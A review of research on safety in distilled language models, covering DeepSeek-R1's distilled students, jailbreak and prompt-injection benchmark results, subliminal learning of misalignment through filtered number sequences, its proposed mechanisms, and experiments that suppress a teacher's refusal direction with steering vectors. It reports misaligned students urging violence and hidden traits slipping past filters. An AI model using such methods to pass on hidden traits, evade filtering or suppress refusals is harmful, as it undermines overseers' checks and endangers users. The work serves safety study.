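In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that reasons at length before it answers. It also released six smaller Qwen and Llama models that it had trained on R1's reasoning. These are probably the best-known students of a teacher used for its reasoning ability. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the work, and a peer-reviewed version followed in September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Because anyone can download the models, outside researchers have been able to test the students for safety and compare them with earlier models.

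### How DeepSeek trained the students

DeepSeek used sequence distillation. It trained each student for two or three epochs on the same set of about 800,000 written responses, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. About half of the responses were solutions to maths problems, and another quarter were answers to programming tasks.

For the 600,000 reasoning examples, DeepSeek sampled several responses to each problem and kept only the correct ones. It also removed reasoning that was hard to read, such as passages that mixed languages. The other 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and came partly from the data DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3, its ordinary chat model. DeepSeek mentions no safety filter in its description of this data.

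The reasoning examples came from a version of R1 that had not yet gone through the last stage of training, a round of reinforcement learning meant partly to make the model less harmful. Safety tests of the released R1 therefore measure a later version than the teacher, and the teacher may have been less safe.

The table shows what each student started from and how it scored on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, and on the hardest part of GPQA:

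| Student | Starting model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Llama, 8 billion | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Llama, 70 billion | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% | 65.2% |

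R1 itself scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond. Even the smallest student scored about three times as high on AIME as GPT-4o, a leading chat model at the time, which scored 9.3%. DeepSeek's comparison gives no scores for the starting models, so the gain from distillation can't be calculated for each student. The closest baseline is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher. It scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size.

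The second column matters for the safety tests because only the largest student started from an instruction-tuned model, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. The other five started from models that had only been pretrained, so they had no refusal training to lose.

### R1's own safety record

DeepSeek's online service filters R1's answers. If a conversation contains certain keywords, DeepSeek-V3 reviews it and the service can withdraw the answer. People who download R1 don't get this filter, and a student can't learn it from R1's text, so the relevant figures here are those measured without it.

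DeepSeek wrote 1,120 risky questions in Chinese and English and had GPT-4o judge the answers. It then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals:

| Model | Unsafe answers | Unsafe answers with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 13.8% | 29.7% |

DeepSeek calls R1's safety moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. This is fair for the plain questions but not for the jailbreaks, where R1 gave almost three times as many unsafe answers as GPT-4o. With the filter on, R1's rate of unsafe answers to jailbreaks fell to 4.3%.

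R1 also scored only 35.0% for safety on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, compared with 67.0% for V3. DeepSeek attributes the low score to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. But R1's score rose to 58.0% when the judge saw only the final answer. Much of the unsafe material was therefore in the reasoning, which makes up most of what the students trained on.

### Llama before and after distillation

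*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the largest student with Llama-3.3-70B, the model it started from. It also reports results for R1, so readers can see whether the student moved towards its teacher.

| Test | Measure | Llama before | Llama after | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench, 5,694 prompts on many kinds of harm | Safe responses | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
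| Requests for help with cyberattacks, 377 prompts | Safe responses | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code, 500 prompts | Safe responses | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Phishing, 200 conversations | Conversations with no attack | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt injection, 251 cases | Successful attacks | 25.1% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Jailbreaks, 810 prompts | Successful attacks | 82.1% | 74.6% | 73.9% |
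| Harmless requests that sound risky, 250 prompts | Full answers | 96.8% | 94.8% | 96.0% |

Safety fell most clearly in the code test, where the share of safe responses dropped by 27 points, and in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in the model's input. The drop on AIR-Bench was smaller but was measured on thousands of prompts. The changes in phishing and cyberattacks are weak evidence because they amount to eight conversations and about 18 prompts.

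Zhou and colleagues conclude that distillation reduced safety in all their tests, but the student resisted slightly more of their jailbreaks than Llama had. They describe reasoning models noticing the danger while thinking and then giving a fairly safe answer, which may explain the student's higher resistance. The student also did 11 points better than Llama on AIR-Bench's hate and toxicity questions.

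The student also changed in ways that a count of unsafe answers doesn't show. When it did attempt phishing, a grading model gave its social-engineering skills an average of 1.96 out of 5, compared with 1.61 for Llama. A model that reasons better can do more harm even if it is no more willing to help. On AIR-Bench, 46.0% of the student's answers were safe, but only 40.4% of its reasoning was. In one example, an R1 model was asked how to infiltrate the United Nations' network, and it went through phishing emails and attacks on contractors in its reasoning before it refused.

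### The Chinese-language tests

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested all six students in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, using the benchmark CHiSafetyBench. It has multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content and open questions that a model should refuse. For the open questions, they measured how often a model refused, responded responsibly (for example, by steering the user towards something better) or gave a harmful answer.

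On average, the students recognised risky content slightly less often than the models Zhang and colleagues compared them with (74.00% against 76.17%). They also refused slightly less often (59.36% against 60.65%) and gave fewer responsible responses (50.65% against 55.58%). However, they gave fewer harmful answers (3.13% against 5.58%). Every student did worse at recognising discrimination, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student did worst, at 36.09% against 61.52%.

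For five of the six students, Zhang and colleagues used the wrong model for the results they describe as before distillation. They tested an instruction-tuned model, such as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but DeepSeek had started from the plain pretrained version. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) correctly treats the instruction-tuned model and the student as separate models developed from the same base. A gap between their results could mean that training on DeepSeek's data instilled less caution than Alibaba's instruction tuning did, but it can't show that distillation removed caution the student once had.

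These five comparisons may even be evidence that the data passed on some good behaviour. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student refused 62.85% of the risky questions, almost the same as the instruction-tuned model's 63.71%, although it never had that model's safety training. It could have learned to refuse from DeepSeek's examples or during pretraining. Testing the undistilled base model would help to tell which.

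The 70-billion-parameter Llama student is the only one with a true before-and-after comparison. Zhang and colleagues report averages for the six students and for the six plus R1, and the difference between them gives R1's approximate scores:

| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky content recognised | 87.4% | 82.6% | 71.4% |
| Refusals | 52.5% | 55.1% | 67.6% |
| Responsible responses | 50.3% | 53.8% | 67.2% |
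| Harmful answers | 6.9% | 3.5% | 0.7% |

Distillation made this student worse at recognising risky content but better on the other three measures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama had seen little Chinese in pretraining and that DeepSeek's data improved its understanding of the questions.

They then fine-tuned all the models on about 50,000 examples that combined safety data with step-by-step reasoning. The six students' average refusal rate rose to 66.92%, and harmful answers fell to 1.55%. Maths and science scores changed little, while programming scores fell by between 0.3 and 4.1 points. This modest amount of further training reduced the students' weaknesses, whatever their cause, at least on this benchmark.

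### Did the students inherit R1's weaknesses?

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nothing in the data is harmful. Zhou and colleagues prefer this explanation to blaming the teacher, despite R1's poor record. They cite a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning compromises a model's safety even when the user doesn't intend it. De Muri and colleagues' clean-teacher baseline also supports this explanation, since maths data made their students more harmful, and three-quarters of DeepSeek's data was maths and code.

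Even training meant to improve safety can have this effect. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), researchers tried to distil safe behaviour into three small instruction-tuned models, but jailbreaks then succeeded more often against all three. In a preliminary follow-up, they trained the models only on simple refusals. The jailbreak success rate still rose by 6.98 points for Gemma-2-2B, but it fell by 1.71 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.67 for Llama-3-8B. All three also became worse at maths, so a narrow set of training examples can damage abilities as well as safeguards.

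Erosion of Llama's safeguards can therefore explain why the model became less safe on most of the English tests. It doesn't so easily explain why the same student resisted more jailbreaks, refused more of the risky Chinese questions and gave fewer harmful answers to them. If erosion were the only effect of distillation, those results should have got worse too.

Imitation of R1 fits the overall pattern better. On all 11 measures in the two Llama tables, the student moved in R1's direction, whether that was safer or less safe. In the jailbreak and prompt-injection tests, it ended up within about a point of R1. But several of the movements are weak evidence. On AIR-Bench, Llama and R1 started only 1.3 points apart and the student finished well below both. It also finished below both in the code test. Imitating the released R1 can't explain those results, so either erosion added to the effect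 or the earlier version of R1 that wrote the data was less safe.

Factors other than R1's dispositions could also explain why the student's safety behaviour moved towards R1's. Any teacher that reasons at length might help a student notice a jailbreak, and any teacher that writes good Chinese might help Llama with Chinese questions. The student could have learned a way of working through problems from R1, with the changes in safety as a side effect.

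A later test has the same difficulty. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), R1's 8-billion-parameter Llama student scored above 38% on a set of safety tests where lower is better, while Qwen3-8B, another reasoning model of the same size, scored 19.57%. The gap could come from R1, but the two models also had different base models and training, and the comparison includes no scores from before distillation.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train a second Llama student on the same questions, using a teacher that reasons as well as R1 but has a better safety record. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues did this. Their results support a warning that a student can lose safeguards while its benchmark scores rise, and that developers should test it again after distillation, but they don't establish that a safer teacher would have prevented the loss. Some of the experiments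 on Gemini's traits, described later, do swap the teacher. Another approach is to remove reasoning and harmful content from the training data and test whether the teacher's misalignment still passes to the student.

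## Number sequences that pass on a teacher's misalignment

Cloud and colleagues ran this kind of test in July 2025. Their teachers wrote lists of numbers, code or solutions to maths problems, and the researchers removed anything that referred to the teacher's trait. The students still acquired the trait. The researchers call this subliminal learning, meaning that a student picks up a trait from data whose content is unrelated to it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a peer-reviewed version of the work, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. The finding is a problem for developers who hope to make an unsafe teacher usable by filtering its output.

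### How the experiments worked

In each main experiment, Cloud and colleagues made a teacher by giving a model a trait, either with a system prompt or by fine-tuning. The teacher then did a narrow task, such as continuing a series of numbers. The researchers filtered its responses and fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the rest. Finally, they asked the student about something else, such as its favourite animal.

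Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, closely followed this procedure with smaller models and printed samples of their data. In the system prompt, they told the teacher that it absolutely loves owls and thinks about them all the time. In one request, they gave it the series 817, 53, 29, 751, 372 and asked for at most ten more numbers of up to three digits. The teacher repeated the series and added 43, 19, 582, 291 and 857. They kept a response only if it was a list of positive whole numbers below 1,000 with the same separator throughout, and collected 30,000 such lists for each teacher.

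In Cloud and colleagues' best-known result, the teacher was GPT-4.1 with a system prompt about owls. A student trained on its numbers named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the press release for the *Nature* paper. *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, a report by the news agency EFE, adds that students named their teacher's choice considerably more often across ten animals and trees.

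### Misalignment in numbers and reasoning

A fondness for owls is a convenient trait to study because it is harmless and easy to count. To test a more serious trait, Cloud and colleagues made a misaligned teacher by fine-tuning a model on insecure code, which produces emergent misalignment. They had it write number sequences and removed those containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining sequences still became misaligned. EFE reports that students of this kind explicitly encouraged crime and violence, and the headline of Hughes (2026), *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, quotes one of their answers.

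Another experiment trained students on step-by-step reasoning about maths problems, which is much closer to how developers distil real models. Cloud and colleagues kept only responses with correct answers and no sign of misalignment in the reasoning. Students of the misaligned teacher became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not, so erosion of safeguards can't explain the difference. The result suggests that DeepSeek's filter for correct reasoning would not by itself stop a trait from passing to a student with the same base model.

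Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed hidden references to the trait. They asked language models to classify the data, put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it could pick up the trait from them, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably found the trait. Hadley and Gultepe also recount that shuffling the numbers within each response destroyed the signal. Shuffling leaves the same numbers in the data, so it should have had little effect if the student had been learning from individual numbers with some special meaning.

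### Tests with different base models

The trait usually failed to pass when teacher and student had different base models. Numbers written by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of a GPT-4.1 nano student but not those of a Qwen2.5 student. Most pairs of different GPT models also showed no reliable transfer. This is further evidence that the numbers contained no overlooked references to owls, because a hint that one capable model can read should be readable by another.

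GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception because they passed traits to each other. Cloud and colleagues think this happened because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved set of weights. Developers therefore can't tell from product names whether two models share a base, and companies that sell models don't always say.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues wrote that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the *Nature* version, loosens this condition in its abstract to "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models". Two models that behave alike might then be close enough even if their weights have different origins. Cloud and colleagues also called in 2025 for safety tests that look deeper than behaviour, and the *Nature* abstract adds that evaluators may need to examine where models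 and training data came from.

Subliminal learning of the kind found here is unlikely to explain the changes in the Llama student's safety, because R1 and its distilled students don't share a base model. The Llama student also trained on R1's full reasoning, so it had plenty of ordinary content to learn from.

### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem about students that start from the same weights as the teacher. One sufficiently small gradient step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, can't move such a student away from the teacher, and in general moves it closer.

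The core of the proof is short, and Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a version of it. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0 + \Delta$ the teacher's weights after it has acquired the trait. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the outputs of a model with weights $\theta$ on input $x$. With squared error as the loss, the student minimises

$$L_{\text{imitate}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \lVert f(x;\theta) - f(x;\theta_0+\Delta)\rVert^2$$

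If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J_x\Delta$, where $J_x$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One gradient step of size $\eta$ then changes the student's weights by

$$\delta = \eta\sum_x J_x^\top J_x\,\Delta$$

To see whether this points in the teacher's direction, take its inner product with $\Delta$:

$$\Delta^\top\delta = \eta\sum_x \lVert J_x\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

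A sum of squares can't be negative, whatever the inputs are. The result for traits follows if the teacher acquired its trait in one small gradient step on some loss $L_{\text{trait}}$, so that $\Delta = -\varepsilon\nabla L_{\text{trait}}(\theta_0)$. The student's step then changes that loss by about

$$\nabla L_{\text{trait}}(\theta_0)^\top\delta = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\sum_x \lVert J_x\Delta\rVert^2 \le 0$$

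So imitating the teacher on lists of numbers also makes the student slightly better at whatever the teacher was trained to do, including things unrelated to numbers.

Suppose a model has two weights, its output on number prompts is $w_1 + 2w_2$, and learning to love owls changed the teacher's weights by (3, 1). The teacher's output on those prompts is then 5 higher than before. To match it, a student with the same base moves its weights in the direction (1, 2), so both go up, as the teacher's did. In a student with a different base, the output on the same prompts might be $2w_2 - w_1$. That student would raise its output by moving its weights in the direction (−1, 2). The inner product of this direction with (3, 1) is −1, so its weights would move slightly against the teacher's weight change while it learned to imitate the teacher's output.

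Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small MNIST classifier. The network has one output for each of the ten digits and a few extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher trains on handwritten digits using only the digit outputs, but its extra outputs change too because they depend on the same inner layers. The student starts from the same weights and learns to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It learns to classify digits even though its training includes no digit images, labels or digit outputs. In the experiment by Hinton and colleagues, by contrast, the student trained without any images of a 3, but its training did include the probability of "3" that the teacher assigned to other digits.

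In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), Kitkana and Arora repeated this experiment 100 times with three extra outputs. The students' accuracy averaged 55.28% (chance is about 10%) and ranged from 26% to 76% between runs.

### What the theorem leaves out

The guarantee covers only one step of training, but a real student takes thousands. After the first step, the student's weights are no longer $\theta_0$, so the derivation doesn't apply exactly. Kitkana and Arora measured, throughout training, whether the gradient for imitating the extra outputs agreed with the gradient for classifying digits. It did on 78% of steps, but the agreement was very slight, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). When they removed the part of each update that agreed with the digit gradient, the students imitated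 the extra outputs as well as before, but their accuracy on digits fell to 10.14%. Nearly all of the transfer therefore came from this slight agreement, repeated over many steps.

The approximation also holds only if the teacher stays close to its starting weights. Zhang and Chen trained teachers that moved progressively further from those weights. The students improved at first, because the teachers were better at the task and had more to pass on, but then the students got worse. A heavily fine-tuned teacher might therefore pass on less of a trait than a lightly fine-tuned one.

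The inequality also allows the effect to be zero. In the two-weight model, a teacher whose weights changed by (2, −1) would give exactly the same output on number prompts as before, so the student would learn nothing. Zhang and Chen found a similar result in real networks. They trained networks on both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. Students with the same starting weights as the teacher learned to imitate only its digit outputs, on ordinary images of digits. In a small, simple network, the students made the clothing mistake 41% as often as their teachers, with a standard error of 16 points. In convolutional networks, a standard design for images, they hardly made it at all. Sharing a base is therefore not enough, because the change in the teacher must also affect the outputs the student imitates.

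In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied which conditions strengthen the signal in the MNIST experiment. They show mathematically that the number of extra outputs limits how much can pass through them. They also explain that random noise works better than real images because it activates all of the network's internal features, while structured images activate only some. In their experiments, transfer required shared starting weights, which is a stricter condition than the *Nature* abstract's "behaviourally matched". The theorem shows that shared weights are sufficient for its guarantee, but not whether they are necessary for transfer.

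The theorem also assumes that the student matches the teacher's outputs directly, but a language model trained by sequence distillation sees only tokens sampled from those outputs. And it doesn't explain why some traits pass more easily than others.

### Entangled tokens and divergence tokens

In 2025, Zur and colleagues proposed an early explanation of this effect in language models, called token entanglement. A model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its internal representation, so unrelated tokens have to share some directions. Raising the probability of "owl" might then also raise the probability of a number such as 087. On this account, a teacher that prefers owls writes 087 a little more often, and a student that learns to write 087 comes to prefer owls.

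Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues tested this in *Towards understanding subliminal learning* (ICLR 2026). In their tests, traits still passed when the training data contained no entangled tokens, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the signal to a small number of divergence tokens, which occur where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens after the same preceding text.

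Suppose an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher have both written "43, 19". The student can learn which teacher it is copying from the next token only if the two would continue differently, for example if the owl teacher would write 582 and the cat teacher 528. At most positions in a number sequence, both would write the same token, which helps explain why people and classifiers find nothing unusual in the data. Hadley and Gultepe also report, from the same paper, that paraphrasing the data destroys the signal. A later section describes attempts to block transfer by masking divergence tokens in ordinary answers.

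Divergence tokens show where in the data the signal is, but not how a preference for 582 over 528 turns into a preference for owls.

### Steering-vector distillation

Blank and colleagues offer an explanation based on steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. They argue that a system prompt such as "You love cats" has much the same effect on the teacher as adding one steering vector, and that the student learns to add a similar vector to its own activations.

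They measured both vectors. In the formulas below, $h$ is the original model's activations, $h_S$ is the student's, and the average is over prompts $x$ that ask for numbers:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\right]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_S(\text{neutral prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\right]$$

The student's vector grew more similar to the teacher's during training. For students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1. Blank and colleagues then tested whether the vectors caused the transfer. When they removed the teacher's vector while it wrote numbers but kept the system prompt, its students acquired almost none of the trait. When they added the vector without a system prompt, the students did acquire it. Undoing the student's change along its own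 vector removed more than half of the trait.

This account explains how numbers can pass on a preference that nobody can find in them. Adding a vector for cats to the model's activations makes it talk about cats and slightly shifts its choice of numbers, in ways peculiar to that model. Filtering removes any talk of cats but leaves the shifted numbers. A student with the same base model can predict those numbers better by adding the same vector to its own activations, which also makes it prefer cats.

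The account also predicts which traits will pass. Blank and colleagues added a vector for each of 16 animals to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and counted how often the model then named that animal. This rate had a correlation of 0.752 with the student's preference for the animal after training on numbers. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never led the model to name them, and students didn't learn to prefer them. In related experiments, students also learned random vectors with no meaning, but didn't take on any recognisable trait.

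Transfer depended heavily on the training method. Blank and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, with an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Plain gradient descent failed to produce transfer, because a few weights with very large gradients dominated the updates. This is surprising, since the theorem is about plain gradient descent, which did produce transfer in the MNIST experiment. The effect also disappeared in all three models they tested when they trained every weight.

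Other researchers dispute both restrictions. Blank and colleagues mention concurrent work that got the effect with plain gradient descent after careful tuning, but they could not reproduce that result. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Lawrence Feng claims that LoRA adapters of any size can show the effect with a suitable learning rate and enough data. Developers shouldn't assume that training all of a student's weights will protect it.

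### A dispute about teachers with system prompts

Hadley and Gultepe dispute an important part of this account. They gave some teachers a preference by adding a steering vector and others by using a system prompt. Students of the steered teachers learned the vector, with a sharp peak at the layer where the researchers added it. Students of the prompted teachers showed only a slight similarity, in the last few layers, although they picked up the preference at least as well.

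Part of the disagreement may come from how each group measured the teacher's vector. Blank and colleagues compared activations with and without the teacher's system prompt. Hadley and Gultepe derived theirs by comparing the request "Tell me about cats" with the same request about other animals, and the system prompt may have changed the teacher in a different direction. But they also trained a single vector on the prompted teachers' numbers. This should have transferred the preference if one vector was enough, but it didn't do so reliably. They used different models (Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B) and trained the vector at only one layer, so this doesn't refute Blank and colleagues' results on Qwen, but it suggests that one vector isn't the whole explanation for every model.

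*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.63 between the change in a student and the change produced by its teacher's system prompt, across 30 students and six teacher traits. The students moved 26% of the way along their teachers' directions. After the researchers centred the vectors, each student's was still closest to its own teacher's, but the cosine fell to 0.31, so some of the original similarity seems to be common to all the students rather than specific to a trait.

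Hadley and Gultepe attribute the signal to accidental features of the weights. A cat-loving model might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives, which would be a meaningful connection. Or thinking about cats might change its choice of numbers in ways that have no meaning. To test which, they added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy model as teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful connections and add meaningless ones. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

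This result supports the idea that the connection is accidental, and it agrees with Blank and colleagues' view that the signal in the numbers is specific to one model. But it comes from only one way of adding noise, and Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that they can't be certain accidental connections drive the effect in ordinary models.

### Why so much data is needed

Experiments on subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of number sequences. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked whether a smaller dataset contains too little information about the trait or contains enough but noise hides it.

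In a simplified experiment, the teacher was a model with a known steering vector added, and the student could learn only a vector of its own, so the match between the two could be measured exactly. Some students trained on the tokens the teacher had written, as in sequence distillation, and others on the teacher's full probabilities for the same text, as in logit distillation. Students trained on full probabilities recovered the teacher's vector almost perfectly from a few hundred sequences, while those trained on written tokens remained well short of that even after tens of thousands. A few hundred sequences therefore contain enough information, and the difficulty comes from noise in the sampled tokens.

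The puzzle was that the two kinds of training begin with almost identical gradients. Chen and colleagues explain this by looking separately at each direction in which the student's vector can move. Some directions change the predicted numbers a lot and others hardly at all. Let $\lambda$ measure how strongly a direction affects the numbers, $a$ the size of the teacher's vector in that direction, $N$ the number of training tokens, $\eta$ the learning rate and $k$ the number of steps. The expected squared error in the student's vector is then approximately

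$$(1-\eta\lambda)^{2k}\,a^2 + \frac{\left[1-(1-\eta\lambda)^k\right]^2}{N\lambda}$$

The left-hand term is what the student hasn't yet learned, and it shrinks with every step while the right-hand term, sampling noise, grows. Students that train on full probabilities don't have this noise term.

For example, let $\eta$ be 0.5, $a$ be 0.1 and $N$ be 10,000. In a direction with $\lambda = 1$, the student recovers 99.9% of the teacher's value in ten steps, with a typical error from noise of 0.01. In a direction with $\lambda = 0.01$, it recovers only 5% in ten steps. After a thousand steps it recovers 99%, but by then the typical error from noise is about 0.1, as large as the teacher's value. Reducing that error to 0.01 would take a hundred times as many tokens.

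According to the formula, students trained on written tokens should improve at first and then get worse, and more data should delay the turning point. Chen and colleagues observed both. With 500 sequences, the error was lowest after 100 steps and then rose, while with 8,000 sequences it was lowest after 880 steps. New responses to the same 500 prompts helped as much as new prompts did, as expected if extra data helps by averaging out the noise.

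This fits well with divergence tokens, because if only a few positions distinguish one teacher from another, the rest add sampling noise and very little signal. It also fits Blank and colleagues' diagnosis that LoRA weights cause the trouble with plain gradient descent. Chen and colleagues used it successfully, but they trained a single vector instead of LoRA weights.

The result may also mean that logit distillation can pass on a hidden trait with far less data than sequence distillation when the teacher and student share a base model. Chen and colleagues caution that they studied small, known vectors. They have not tested whether the same explanation holds for teachers with system prompts or for students trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning.

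### What the accounts predict for different bases

| Account | What the student learns | Prediction for a student with a different base |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-initialisation theorem | A change in weights partly in the teacher's direction | No guarantee either way |
| Divergence tokens | The teacher's choices at a few positions | None without a further explanation of how those choices produce the trait |
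| Steering-vector distillation | A vector similar to the teacher's | Little or no transfer through unrelated data |
| Accidental features of the weights | The teacher's detailed pattern of activations | No transfer unless the two models start out very similar |
| Noisy inverse (Chen and colleagues) | The teacher's vector, blurred by sampling noise | Not addressed, since teacher and student are always the same model |

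The accounts mostly address different questions, so more than one can be right. But Blank and colleagues do disagree with Hadley and Gultepe about whether students of prompted teachers learn a single vector. Both groups expect unrelated data to transmit traits poorly when the teacher and student are different models.

Blank and colleagues tested this prediction without training any students. They checked whether adding a model's vector for a trait helped it predict text written by a model with the same trait. The vectors helped most reliably on text from the same model. OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers and made no difference to its predictions of Qwen's ordinary text. But with two versions of OLMo from the same family, each version's vectors did help it predict the other's text.

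Their account leaves more room for transfer through ordinary answers, because a vector also has effects that don't depend on the model, such as making it talk about cats. Any student can learn from those effects if nobody filters them out. The experiments described later on cross-family transfer through ordinary answers test this.

### Simple traits and artificial tasks

Cloud and colleagues acknowledge in the *Nature* paper that favourite animals and trees are simplistic traits, and that more research is needed on how complex traits might pass to a student, as Nature Asia reports. They also say that the mechanism remains unclear. The tasks are artificial too, since no developer would distil a model only on lists of random numbers. The experiments with code and maths reasoning are more realistic, but the researchers still gave the teacher its trait deliberately.

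Later studies of the mechanism, by Blank and colleagues, Hadley and Gultepe, and Chen and colleagues, mainly tested preferences for animals, along with some emotions and writing styles. None of their main experiments used a misaligned teacher. Other researchers have linked emergent misalignment to directions in a model's activations, which is some reason to expect these studies' explanations to extend to misalignment. But results varied a lot between models and even between animals. Blank and colleagues found much weaker transfer in Gemma-3-4b than in Qwen2.5-7B, and their students needed ten passes through the data instead of two to learn a preference for peacocks. A tendency to deceive users might pass more easily than a preference for owls, or not at all, depending on how the model represents it.

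## How much of a teacher's misalignment reaches the student

Cloud and colleagues showed that a misaligned teacher can pass on its misalignment through filtered data. A developer also needs to know how much passes, and whether a slightly compromised teacher is much safer than a badly compromised one. Two groups measured this for unsafe behaviour in 2026, and another group had already studied how often students repeat a teacher's ordinary mistakes.

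### Weakening a teacher's refusals by degrees

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, started with two chat models that normally refuse harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They weakened the refusals with a steering vector, relying on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. To find this direction, they recorded each model's activations on 148 harmful and 165 harmless prompts and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They then added a multiple of the resulting vector $v$ to the activations $h$ in eight middle layers while the teacher was writing:

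$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The parameter $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Negative values suppress refusals, and König and colleagues used five, from −0.05 to −0.25.

At each steering strength, the teacher answered the same 1,000 harmless prompts. The researchers discarded repetitive or broken answers and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. They also trained a control student on the unsteered model's answers to the same prompts. GPT-4.1 then judged how often each model gave unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public safety test.

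To measure transfer, König and colleagues divide the student's increase in unsafe answers by the teacher's. If $r$ is the rate of unsafe answers, the transfer ratio is

$$R = \frac{r_{\text{student}} - r_{\text{control student}}}{r_{\text{teacher}} - r_{\text{unsteered teacher}}}$$

A ratio of 0 means that none of the teacher's increase reached the student, and 1 means that all of it did. The control student is the clean-teacher baseline here. For Qwen at the greatest strength, the ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61.

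| $\alpha$ | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Ratio | Llama teacher | Llama student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 6% | | 1% | 2% | |
| −0.05 | 5% | 7% | 1.00 | 4% | 3% | 0.33 |
| −0.10 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| −0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| −0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| −0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

In Qwen, the student's unsafe answers increased smoothly at every step. Llama seemed to have a threshold: its students gave unsafe answers between 1% and 5% of the time until the strength reached −0.20, when the rate jumped to 25%. König and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training is stronger and limits transfer until the teacher is severely compromised.

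The threshold may be less sharp than it looks. The Llama teacher's rate of unsafe answers jumped from 45% to 94% in one step, so we can't tell whether the students would have changed suddenly or steadily between those rates. Llama and Qwen do seem to differ. A Llama teacher that gave unsafe answers 45% of the time produced a student at 5%, while a Qwen teacher at 59% produced a student at 25%.

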